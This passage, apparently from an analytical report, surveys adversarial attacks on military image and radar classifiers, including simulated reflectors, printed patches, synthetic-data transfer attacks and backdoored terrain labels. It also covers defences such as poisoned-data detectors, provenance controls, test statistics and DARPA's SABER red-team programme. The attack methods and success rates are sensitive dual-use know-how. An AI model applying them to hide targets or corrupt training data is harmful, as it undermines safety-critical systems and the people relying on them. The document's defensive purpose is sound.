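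The attack did not let the enemy choose what a vehicle would be mistaken for. Each type of vehicle was mostly mistaken for two to five others. A bulldozer, for example, tended to be classified as a lorry, an anti-aircraft gun or a T-62. Some of those errors would draw attention to the vehicle instead of deflecting it.

The 2022 method also often places its simulated reflectors in the vehicle's radar shadow, according to *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (Ye, Kannan and colleagues, 2023), a study funded by the US Army Research Laboratory. Few pulses reach the shadow, so a real reflector there would hardly appear in the image. The shadow also moves when the radar does. Ye and colleagues therefore restricted the reflectors to the vehicle itself. Under that restriction, their method fooled nine classifiers more often than the 2022 method did. Much of the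 earlier method's success evidently depended on unrealistic positions.

The reflector's shape also matters. In the 2022 study, long structures whose echoes spread over several pixels succeeded 57.5 per cent of the time, about 35 percentage points more often than compact ones such as the three-plate corner reflector, which is cheap and easy to carry. But the team did not let any reflector outshine the brightest point of the vehicle. Software often rescales a radar image to its brightest point, so a stronger reflector makes the whole vehicle look dimmer. In a smaller test, allowing the reflector to be just 0.5 decibels brighter than the vehicle raised the average success rate from 45.6 to 69.0 per cent.

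An enemy will rarely know the exact direction from which a radar will look. Earlier attacks depended on knowing this direction and on aiming each reflector perfectly. *SAIPAS* instead computes reflector positions that work over a range of angles. Four simulated reflectors fooled one known network 69.1 per cent of the time.

The most recent of these attacks warps the image instead of adding to it. *SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, January 2026) divided each MSTAR image into a grid of nine cells and computed small shifts of the cells' centres. It allowed larger shifts in the eight outer cells than in the middle one, because networks rely heavily on the background and people are less likely to notice changes there. The attack succeeded 78.6 per cent of the time on average against eight known networks. Against a ResNet it succeeded 81.7 per cent of the time, and adversarial training reduced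 that only to 63.0 per cent.

All of these radar attacks altered image files, and none of the teams built a reflector. Warping would be especially hard to reproduce on the ground, because an enemy would have to shift the apparent position of soil as well as metal. The warping team acknowledges that this "remains challenging" and suggests that deceptive jamming, which sends the radar false echoes, might one day make it possible.

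### Attacks prepared with synthetic data

An attacker without access to the target model or its training images can still measure the vehicle it wants to hide, because it owns that vehicle. It can then build an accurate 3D model of the vehicle and simulate how it would appear on enemy radar. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tests whether such simulations are enough to attack the target model.

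They used SAMPLE's 1,345 pairs of simulated and measured images. The experiment had four steps:

1. Train eleven target networks on the measured images.
2. Train a stand-in network on the simulated images alone.
3. Use the stand-in to compute a faint pattern for each simulated image, changing no pixel by more than about 6 per cent of the brightness range.
4. Add each pattern to the measured partner of that image and show the result to the target networks.

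Random noise of the same strength fooled the targets less than 0.2 per cent of the time. The table shows how often the computed patterns fooled them, with the same basic attack method in every row.

| Stand-in network | Trained on | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Measured images | 51.9% |
| ResNet-18 | Simulated images | 25.0% |
| ResNet-18, tuned | Simulated images | 47.4% |
| ConvNeXt, tuned | Simulated images | 52.7% |

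The tuning uses no measured data. It changes the stand-in so that the most damaging direction for a simulated image stays much the same when noise is added to the image. Directions that stay stable under noise are more likely to remain damaging on a real image. With a better attack method, the tuned ConvNeXt reached 58 per cent. Better methods also helped attackers with measured data, the best of whom reached about 80 per cent.

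Simulated reflectors did less well. In a test of only 100 images, three reflectors computed on the simulated images fooled four target networks 26.3 per cent of the time, or 35.3 per cent after tuning.

The experiment makes the attacker's task easier than it would be in practice, because SAMPLE's simulations copy the measured vehicles almost exactly and share their viewing angles. A real attacker would have to estimate the radar's settings and position. When the team trained the stand-in and the targets on different random parts of the data, the attack became weaker. But adding speckle or blur to the simulated images made little difference, which suggests that the vehicle's structure matters more than image quality. The targets had also trained on the same images that were attacked, so the results do not show how well the attack would work on new ones.

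Armies have good reason to protect measured images and finished models, since attackers who had them did better in the study. They have less reason to keep simulators secret, because the physics is well known and a capable state can write its own simulator and scan its own tanks. Publishing a paired dataset such as SAMPLE probably helps attackers more than publishing a simulator would, because they can check whether a pattern computed on a simulated image also works on a real one. Defenders can use the same data to run the same check, which few other public datasets allow.

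Training images that make a classifier more accurate can also make it less useful for attacking other classifiers. When Peng and colleagues added noise to the stand-in's training images, its accuracy on measured images rose from 66 to 91 per cent, but its attacks succeeded less often. The fully tuned stand-in produced the most successful attacks, yet it correctly identified only 47 per cent of the measured images. A data release that looks harmless because classifiers trained on it perform poorly could therefore still be useful to an enemy.

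The target classifiers in this study were trained on measured images. A classifier trained on simulated images might be easier to attack, particularly if its developers used a public simulator and downloaded 3D models. An attacker could then reproduce much of the training set and train a stand-in that resembles the target far more closely. The study did not test this case, although it is likely to arise with new enemy vehicles.

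### RAND's case for ordinary concealment

Zhang and colleagues at RAND concluded that attacks designed to hide objects from AI pose less risk to the US military than academic papers imply. They reasoned that an enemy who can alter image files must already be inside the network, where they could do more damage in other ways. An enemy outside the network has to change the physical scene, and nets, noise or jamming are often cheaper and more reliable for this than a pattern computed to fool the AI.

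The team tested this with a Jeep, a drone and printed patches in high desert with areas of dense foliage. The drone filmed from ground level up to 400 feet (about 120 metres), and the attackers had full knowledge of all three detectors. The patches reduced detection almost to zero when pasted into image files. When printed and attached to the Jeep, they could still confuse the detectors from low altitude, but not from above about 100 feet (30 metres), where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The team estimated that a patch would have to be at least as large as a football field to work from realistic distances.

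They also argued that even a patch that worked 99 per cent of the time would fail on a moving vehicle. At 30 frames a second, the detector would still find the vehicle in one frame in 100, or about once every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that errors in successive frames are independent. But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next, and the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer.

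The team added a simulated corner reflector to the centre of each vehicle in radar scenes built from MSTAR images, and the detector's mAP fell from 57 to 32. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect, and retraining the detector on images with reflectors brought the score back to 56. A reflector also makes a bright spot that might prompt an analyst to look more closely. A transmitter could insert false information anywhere in a radar scene, but it would have to track the radar very accurately. The false information would deceive people as well as software, so an enemy would have no reason to design the signal for AI alone.

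RAND's claim that ordinary methods are often more effective than computed attacks is less well supported than the drone test's findings. The study measured the two against each other only on audio. A speaker-recognition program was right 82 per cent of the time on normal recordings, 70 per cent after a computed attack, 56 per cent with added static and 32 per cent when the team lowered the sampling rate. But the comparison was unfair because the computed attack was designed to fool transcription software, not speaker recognition. The study also left decoys to future work.

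RAND seems too optimistic about retraining, because it tested its retrained detector on a reflector in the same central position as in the training images. In 2022, Peng and colleagues also trained a network on images with reflectors, but then computed new reflector positions to defeat it. Its accuracy was 80.8 per cent against one reflector, 62.5 against two and 46.3 against three. An ordinary network's accuracy against three was 8.1 per cent, so the training helped a lot but left accuracy far from fully restored.

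Later evidence on printed patches is mixed. Woo and Lee photographed cars from about 40 and 60 metres, above the height at which RAND's patches stopped working. The attackers again knew the model, and a patch of 119 by 84 centimetres on the roof cut the detector's score for the car to between 20 and 34 per cent of its normal value. This casts doubt on RAND's view that a mobile vehicle could not usefully carry a patch on its roof, although a lower score does not always mean the detector misses the car.

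The experiment also supports RAND's warning about digital results. Strips placed around the car worked best in image files, where they reduced the score by up to 85.5 per cent, but the roof patch worked better outdoors. Simulating fog and other weather while computing the patches did not reliably improve them.

The number of pixels the patch fills matters more than altitude. In a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels, Woo and Lee's patch would cover about 4 by 3 pixels, too few to carry a pattern. A drone with a long lens might capture it clearly from several kilometres. RAND's conclusion therefore holds best for satellites and wide-angle cameras on high-flying aircraft, and least well for the small, low-flying drones that now supply much of the imagery in Ukraine.

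Nothing has yet overturned RAND's conclusion for radar, because the attacks have only been simulated. The 2024 study does weaken one of RAND's premises, that computed attacks require too much knowledge of the target. Its attackers had neither the model nor its data, although they still had to alter files.

### How software maps terrain

Armies also use models to map the ground, for instance to plan routes or find river crossings. Instead of drawing a box around an object, such a model gives every pixel a class, such as road, forest, building or water. Researchers call this semantic segmentation. For each pixel i the model computes a score z_k(i) for every class k and chooses the highest:

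class(i) = argmax_k z_k(i).

Training minimises the average error over every pixel in all the images. The model also uses the surroundings of each pixel, since a grey patch is more likely to be a bridge if there is water on both sides. Other software can then use the map to plan a route, for example by treating water as impassable and forest as slow.

Accuracy averaged over pixels can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels covers a square 500 metres wide. A bridge 100 metres long and 8 metres wide fills 200 × 16 = 3,200 pixels, or 0.32 per cent of the image. A model that labelled the whole bridge as water would lose only 0.32 percentage points of accuracy, but the route planner would send a convoy the long way round. If the model instead labelled water as a bridge, the planner could send the convoy to a crossing that does not exist.

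Small errors also add up along a route. If a model labels each crossing correctly 95 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it will label all ten crossings on a route correctly only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

### Bad labels and hidden triggers

Terrain labels often come from existing maps because outlining every road by hand takes too long. Maps go out of date and do not always line up with the image. If a road 8 metres wide, or 16 pixels in the image, is drawn 5 metres to one side, its label covers only 6 pixels of the road's width and wrongly marks 10 pixels of field as road. A model trained on many such labels would learn blurred or displaced roads even if no enemy had tampered with the data.

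An enemy could deliberately add errors to map data used for training. Anyone can edit OpenStreetMap, which some developers already use to lay out synthetic satellite scenes. A false street in those scenes does little harm to the model, because the software draws the street and its label from the same map, so they match. The danger is greater when developers use the map to label real satellite images. If someone has deleted a road from the map, the image still shows the road, but it is labelled "field".

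Deleting one road would barely affect a model trained on thousands of others. As with vehicles, the model's output changes only when more than half of the examples that look alike are mislabeled. Rare features are therefore the easiest to corrupt. In a collection with only 40 pontoon bridges, 21 false labels could be enough. An enemy who only wants to mislead a convoy would do better to alter the convoy's map, which requires no model.

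A backdoor would be harder to notice. As in an attack on a classifier, the attacker adds a trigger to some training images, but changes only the labels of certain pixels, for example from "bridge" to "water". If 1 per cent of the images contain the trigger and the bridge fills 0.32 per cent of each, only about 0.003 per cent of all labels are wrong. A reviewer who checked 10,000 random pixels would probably find no wrong labels.

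The faint-trigger attack on the Zurich Summer land-cover model shows that such backdoors are possible. But the images are of a peaceful city, and the attack does not show how many images an attacker would have to alter in a military collection, or whether a physical marking on the ground could serve as the trigger.

### Fake satellite images

Generative models can produce convincing images of places that do not exist. In 2021 the geographer Bo Zhao and colleagues published a study of "deep fake geography". They used a generative adversarial network to make realistic satellite images that combined the street plan of Tacoma, in Washington state, with the buildings and vegetation of Seattle and then of Beijing. The study was about fooling people and detecting fakes, and did not measure how the images would affect a terrain model's output.

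A fake image could do harm in two ways. As an input, it would make the model's output wrong about one place, even if the model labelled every pixel correctly. As training data, it could teach the model a false rule that the model then applied everywhere, for example if a generator drew a passable track where the label map showed a swamp.

Getting a fake image into the system is the hard part. An army that receives images directly from its own satellites is hard to deceive this way unless the enemy breaks into its network. One that buys images from resellers or collects them from social media is more exposed. The fake also has to match older images of the same place and whatever the next satellite records. Analysts expect vehicles to appear and disappear, but they are likely to check a river crossing that vanishes overnight.

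Tampered 3D scenes, like the *ComplicitSplat* one that disguised a car as bare road, could also supply false examples of terrain.

The evidence on terrain is much thinner than on vehicles. Researchers have measured the success rates of reflector attacks on vehicle classifiers in repeated tests on a standard dataset, and have tested printed patches outdoors. For terrain, the public record consists mainly of altered image files and demonstrations that fakes look real. It contains little on how often a corrupted model would send vehicles down the wrong route, which is the outcome a commander would care about.

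Ordinary methods of disguising terrain have a longer record. Soviet engineers in the Second World War built bridges just below the surface of rivers to hide them from aircraft. In August 2022 Britain's Ministry of Defence reported that Russian forces had almost certainly placed pyramid-shaped radar reflectors in the water beside two damaged bridges over the Dnipro at Kherson. It judged that the reflectors were probably meant to hide the bridges from SAR and possibly from missile-targeting equipment. The report contained no evidence that anyone had computed the reflectors' positions to fool a neural network.

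## Detecting poisoned data and testing for brittleness

Developers can search training images for signs of tampering before using them. If they have already trained a model on poisoned images, more training on trusted images may weaken its backdoor. Only tests on real images show how brittle a classifier is.

### AutoDetect, step by step

Besides attacking military vehicle detectors, Liezenga and colleagues at TNO built AutoDetect, a tool that searches photographs for patches. It needs only the images, so a developer can run it before training a model. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The network rebuilds familiar content well and unfamiliar content badly, so a printed patch should produce a large reconstruction error.

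1. The developer trains the autoencoder on clean photographs. The team used COCO's everyday pictures, and training on military vehicles instead did not improve the results.
2. The autoencoder rebuilds a small set of clean images from the collection under suspicion, and the software records the error at every pixel. For MilCivVeh, the team's own dataset, this set had 99 images.
3. The software slides a window of 25 by 25 pixels across each image of 320 by 320 pixels, one pixel at a time, and averages the error inside it. Each position of the window is a "slice". A bell curve with mean μ and spread σ then summarises the errors of all the clean slices.
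4. For each image under test, the software finds the slice with the largest average error, e_max.
5. It flags the image if

Φ((e_max − μ) / σ) ≥ t,

where Φ gives the share of the bell curve below a value and t is a threshold that the developer sets. The team suggests at least 0.95.

Averaging the error over a slice prevents a single sharp edge from raising an alarm, while a patch that fills the slice raises the error in most of its 625 pixels. Each image contains 296 × 296 = 87,616 overlapping slices. Because the threshold t refers to slices, not images, setting it to 0.95 does not mean that 5 per cent of clean images will raise an alarm. The developer has to measure that rate separately.

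The table compares AutoDetect with other methods by AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned image gets a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Method | MilCivVeh | COCO | VOC2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | 0.941 | 0.965 | 0.970 |
| TRACE | – | 0.924 | 0.939 |
| PAD | 0.902 | 0.633 | 0.725 |
| PaDiM | 0.538 | 0.637 | 0.555 |

TRACE is the closest rival, but its scores come from its developers' own paper, and it needs access to the trained detector. PAD was so slow that the team tested it on only a tenth of the COCO images and a quarter of the VOC2007 images. PaDiM comes from factory inspection, where pictures of a product are nearly identical. Three other factory-inspection methods did no better than random guessing on COCO.

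Half the images in these tests contained a patch, a far higher share than a careful attacker would need. AutoDetect judged 95 per cent of the VOC2007 images correctly. If it misjudged 5 per cent of both clean and poisoned images in a collection of 10,000, of which 100 were poisoned, it would flag 95 poisoned images and 495 clean ones. A reviewer could check those 590 instead of all 10,000, but five poisoned images would remain in the training set.

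### Attacks that AutoDetect would miss

This method is poor at detecting small patches. With the usual 25-pixel window, AUROC on COCO fell to 0.527 for patches 15 pixels wide and 0.503 for patches 10 pixels wide. A 10-pixel patch fills only 100 of the window's 625 pixels, so averaging over the window dilutes its error. Shrinking the window to 15 pixels raised AUROC for 15-pixel patches to 0.831, but even a 10-pixel window reached only 0.632 for 10-pixel patches. The developer also doesn't know in advance what patch size to look for.

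The TNO team doubts that such small patches would do much harm. But when it attacked YOLOv10 by poisoning 30 per cent of the images, the 10-pixel patch had the highest success rate, although wrong labels may explain that result.

Low-contrast patches are also harder to find, and the team does not expect AutoDetect to work well on attacks without a patch, such as a faint pattern over the whole picture. AutoDetect would probably miss DETOUR's mug, because an autoencoder trained on everyday photographs should rebuild a mug well. An attack that changed only the labels would leave no trace in the pixels. A false corner on a 3D model would appear in every image of that vehicle, including the supposedly clean ones used for comparison.

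The patches in these tests existed only in image files. The team did not train a detector on the filtered images to see whether the attack still worked.

### Cleaning from a few verified examples

AutoDetect depends on a reference set that someone has judged clean, and people often miss subtle poisoning. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86 per cent of poisoned images that had faint alterations and correct labels. In the same study, one poisoned image in a supposedly clean set of 100 made another detection method perform worse than choosing at random.

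SAGE uses a smaller set of verified images and includes poisoned ones. For CIFAR-10, the team verified two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned images, 22 in all. A network trained on a separate collection measures the similarity s_ij between each unchecked image i and each verified image j. The software then computes

score_i = Σ_j exp(τ s_ij) g_j / Σ_j exp(τ s_ij),

where g_j is 1 for a poisoned example and 0 for a clean one, and τ sets how much the closest examples count. It removes every image that scores 0.5 or more. An image equally similar to all 22 examples would score 2/22, or 0.09. To reach 0.5, the two poisoned examples must on average carry ten times as much weight as the clean ones.

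The attackers altered 500 of the 50,000 training images without changing any labels. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded. The first two target a single image and use no trigger, while the other four are backdoors.

| Attack | No defence | After SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Bullseye Polytope | 95–100% | 0% |
| Gradient Matching | 75–100% | 0–5% |
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 27.2% |
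| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 34.0% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 46.2% |

SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in attacks without a trigger. It removed at most 2 per cent of the training set, but between a third and a half of the removed images were clean. SAGE was less effective against backdoors, one of which still worked nearly half the time. A rival method, FLARE, reduced the success rates of all four backdoors further, but classifiers trained on the remaining data were only 46 to 55 per cent accurate.

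The 20 clean examples have to cover every class. When the team picked clean examples at random instead, SAGE threw out roughly 1,500 to 2,200 clean images.

The main obstacle is finding the first two poisoned images. Investigators might trace them after a suspicious failure, but before that a developer would have no known examples to start from. An attacker could also make the other poisoned images unlike any that investigators were likely to find. The experiments used small everyday pictures, so a radar developer would probably need a different network to measure similarity.

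### Retraining on trusted images

A developer can also try to remove a backdoor from a trained model by training it further on clean data. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Truong, Jones and colleagues, 2020) tested this by retraining poisoned networks on a smaller set of clean images. On a dataset of flower photographs with a black square as the trigger, the attack success rate for ResNet-50 fell from 75 to 8 per cent, while the model's accuracy on clean images went from 88 to 89 per cent.

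The result depended on the network. For NasNet, the attack success rate fell from 65 to 18 per cent, but even the lower rate could be dangerous in a targeting system. Retraining also failed in some tests with strong patterns that covered the whole image, though a person could easily see those patterns.

The clean flower set had about 800 images, including validation images. An army will seldom have that many trusted real images of a new enemy vehicle. It could retrain on simulated images from a 3D model it built itself, but the study did not test this.

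### Provenance controls

Provenance is a verifiable record of where data came from and how it was changed. To create this record, the software that saves a file computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. The software then signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the file is the one the key's owner signed.

A valid signature does not show that the content is true. If an annotator mistakes a T-62 for a T-72 and signs the label, the wrong label will still have a valid signature.

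| Item | What to record | What a signature cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Sensor, time, place, later edits | That the enemy did not stage the scene |
| Labels | Who assigned or changed each one, and when | That the label is right |
| 3D models | Author, source, version, edits | That the shape matches the real vehicle |
| Simulator code | Version, settings, random seeds | That the physics is right or the code honest |
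| Pretrained weights | Training data, developer, version | That the network has no backdoor |

Bastian's (2025) presentation for the Pentagon research agency DARPA, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, lists eight places to attack a military AI system. Digital signatures help at some of them by exposing changes to a stored database, to data on its way from the sensor, or to the finished model. They don't protect against an enemy who rearranges the scene or deceives the sensor directly, because the resulting file is authentic.

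Simulated images allow a stronger check than photographs do. A second team can regenerate the images from the recorded 3D model, code, settings and random seeds, then compare them with the originals. At Salsa's speed, regenerating 21,600 radar images would take about seven minutes. The comparison would reveal tampering with the finished images or labels, but a corrupted 3D model would produce the same corrupted images both times. To catch that, the second team would have to build its own model of the vehicle from other sources.

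Hershkovitz argues that agencies should require provenance controls from the creation of datasets and models, not only at deployment. This is sensible, since nobody can reliably reconstruct missing provenance records years later. But Hershkovitz concludes that no single layer of defence can reliably prevent poisoning.

### Why an ordinary test misses a backdoor

Han and colleagues point out that a backdoored model looks normal on clean test data because those data do not contain the trigger. The poisoned ResNet-50 in the flower experiment had almost the same accuracy before and after retraining removed most of its backdoor, so a buyer who saw only those two figures could not have told which version was dangerous.

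The National Academies call testing against all possible triggers "intractable". Even a black-and-white patch of 5 by 5 pixels has 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible patterns. The patch could be in any of 15,376 positions in an image of 128 by 128 pixels, giving more than 500 billion combinations of pattern and position. A tester wouldn't need to match the trigger exactly, since similar patterns may also work. But the trigger could also be an object, such as a mug or a reflector, instead of a pixel patch.

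Poisoning that works without a trigger, such as flipped labels, is easier to catch, as long as the test images come from outside the training collection.

### What real test images can establish

Suppose a classifier has a true error rate p under one condition, such as snow. The probability that it makes no errors on n independent test images is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which such a perfect score would have only a 5 per cent chance:

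(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Images tested without an error | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Showing that the error rate is below 1 per cent therefore takes about 300 images for each condition if the model makes no errors, and about 475 if it makes one. Testing ten vehicles in five conditions would take at least 15,000 real images, more than twice the number in MSTAR's training and test sets combined.

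A radar classifier with 87 per cent accuracy will almost certainly make errors on a test of 300 images, which would measure its overall accuracy to within about 4 percentage points. The calculation for a perfect score is more useful for rare and serious mistakes, such as labelling a friendly tank as an enemy one.

Independence is the hardest requirement to meet. A drone that records 30 frames a second collects 300 frames in ten seconds, but they may all show the same tank in the same light. If m frames come from each flight and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of images is roughly

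n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With ten frames from each of 30 flights and a correlation of 0.5 between frames from the same flight, the 300 frames give about as much information as 55 independent ones. A perfect score would then show only that the error rate is below about 5.5 per cent. Adding flights would help far more than adding frames from the same flights.

### Where to use scarce real images

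An army with only a few real images of a new vehicle must decide how to use them. Camus and colleagues compared two radar simulators and concluded that real measurements appear more useful for adjusting a simulator or validating a classifier than for training. Adjusting here means correcting the simulated vehicle's size, the position of its equipment and how strongly its materials reflect radar.

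A real image can be more useful for checking a vehicle's 3D model than for training the classifier. In the basic grid, each vehicle has 2,160 simulated images. If one real image reveals a misplaced fuel tank, correcting the model can improve all of them, whereas adding that image to the training set gives the classifier one more example among 21,600. Comparing the model with real images might also reveal a false corner added by an attacker.

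But the French team did not compare the three uses in an experiment, and other results suggest the opposite. Accuracy on SAMPLE passed 95 per cent when only 1 per cent of the training images were real, although the dataset's simulations already matched the vehicles closely. Adjustment probably comes first when the 3D model is poor, and training may add more once the model is good.

An army should not test on images that it used to adjust the simulator or train the model. A simulator tuned to 50 photographs of one tank will look better on those photographs than on photographs of another tank. With 400 independent images, an army could set aside 300 for a test in one condition and use the other 100 to improve the simulator.

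### Safeguards in use

A classifier can abstain, passing an image to a person instead of naming a class. The simplest rule is to abstain when confidence falls below a threshold. This fails when a model is confidently wrong, as the Air Force's missile program was. It is also a weak defence against a backdoor, because the model has learned to respond to the trigger, often with high confidence.

The opposite failure is abstaining too often. A classifier trained only on simulated images may rate every real image as somewhat unfamiliar. A strict threshold could then reject most real images and leave analysts to review them by hand. Developers need real images to choose a better threshold.

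The National Academies also recommend monitors that watch for falling performance while a system is running. To test a monitor, testers would plant a backdoor in the model, trigger it and check that the monitor detects it. Such monitoring suits attacks that reduce overall performance, but a backdoor that hides one tank on one day would barely change the average.

Sensor fusion combines evidence from several sensors, so an enemy has to deceive more than one. A painted pattern has little effect on radar, and a small metal reflector may not fool a camera. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 10 per cent of vehicles and raise a false alarm on 5 per cent of empty scenes, with independent errors. If the system reports a vehicle when either sensor detects one, it misses 1 per cent of vehicles and raises a false alarm on 9.75 per cent of empty scenes. If it requires both sensors to agree, it misses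 19 per cent of vehicles and raises a false alarm on 0.25 per cent of empty scenes.

| Rule | Vehicles missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Report if either sensor finds a vehicle | 1% | 9.75% |
| Report only if both find one | 19% | 0.25% |

If a system reports a vehicle when either of two sensors detects one, an enemy must hide the vehicle from both, but a decoy needs to fool only one. If the system requires both sensors to detect the vehicle, hiding it from one is enough. Sensor fusion fails when the sensors' errors are not independent. For example, a multispectral cover can hide a vehicle from several sensors. If developers make the camera and radar training images from the same faulty 3D model, both classifiers may learn the same mistake.

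Human review fails when the reviewer has no independent way to check the model's output. An analyst may be able to reject a bad label on a clear photograph, but has much less evidence to judge by when software labels a cluster of radar points "lorry". Hershkovitz warns that analysts and AI systems may both rely on the same corrupted sources, and recommends exercises that test how people behave when AI output is plausible but unreliable. Analysts would be a stronger safeguard if they could consult a source that was not used to train the model.

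### SABER

Laboratory experiments do not show how well these attacks would work on a battlefield. DARPA's programme page, *SABER*, states that nobody has demonstrated adversarial AI attacks in operational settings and that the risks "remain largely unknown". The programme aims to build a red team, a group authorised to imitate an enemy's attacks. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month programme of repeated exercises.

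According to Bastian, who manages the programme, SABER will run two exercises of nine months each. In the first, a ground vehicle drives itself across terrain while the red team tries to slow it down. In the second, a rotary-wing drone attempts a reconnaissance or strike mission while the red team tries to make it fail. The attackers may combine physical objects, computed patterns, hacking and electronic warfare, but the attack must work through the AI, so just crashing the computer would not count.

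DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the red team will receive different amounts of information about the systems, which could show how much secrecy protects a defender in the field. The team must also consider several sensors, including the ground vehicle's colour cameras and laser scanner and the drone's colour and thermal cameras.

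SABER measures the red team's effectiveness as

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C).

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. If a vehicle that averages 10 km/h slows to 6 km/h, P is 0.6. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack on a common scale, and the weights θ add up to 1. The aim is to raise R by 40 per cent between the first and last experiments of each exercise. But R can rise when an attack becomes cheaper without doing more damage, so the separate values will be more informative than the total.

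The work was still at an early stage in 2026. BAE Systems received a $3.89 million contract on 1 February, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). On 4 May, Kitware (2026), an American software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. No exercise results seem to be public yet, and the contract lengths suggest that the programme will run into 2028.

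SABER's results will apply only partly to surveillance classifiers. Its test systems have to navigate or complete a mission, while surveillance classifiers have to identify objects, such as telling a T-62 from a T-72 in a satellite image. Bastian's list of attacks includes staging scenes to poison training data, but the exercises use systems that developers have already built, so they will probably reveal more about evasion than poisoning.

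### Official test rules

The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons already require some testing that accounts for enemy action. The National Academies quote Directive 3000.09, issued in January 2023, which makes the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for judging whether weapons under that office's oversight have met rigorous test standards. The tests must reflect realistic conditions, including "potential adversary action". The quoted passage covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, so it does not clearly apply to software that only marks images for an analyst.

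In March 2025 Bastian contrasted the Pentagon's six phases of cybersecurity testing with its practice for AI security. For AI, the Pentagon thought through requirements and possible attacks and looked for isolated vulnerabilities, but had no equivalent of the later phases, in which testers attack the whole system as an enemy would. Bastian also said that no Pentagon organisation had proper guidelines for certifying and using AI red teams. Bastian made these remarks as an official presenting a new programme to potential contractors, but the National Academies had identified a similar need two years earlier. They called for Air Force red teams to look for likely attacks, which official testers could then check each system against.
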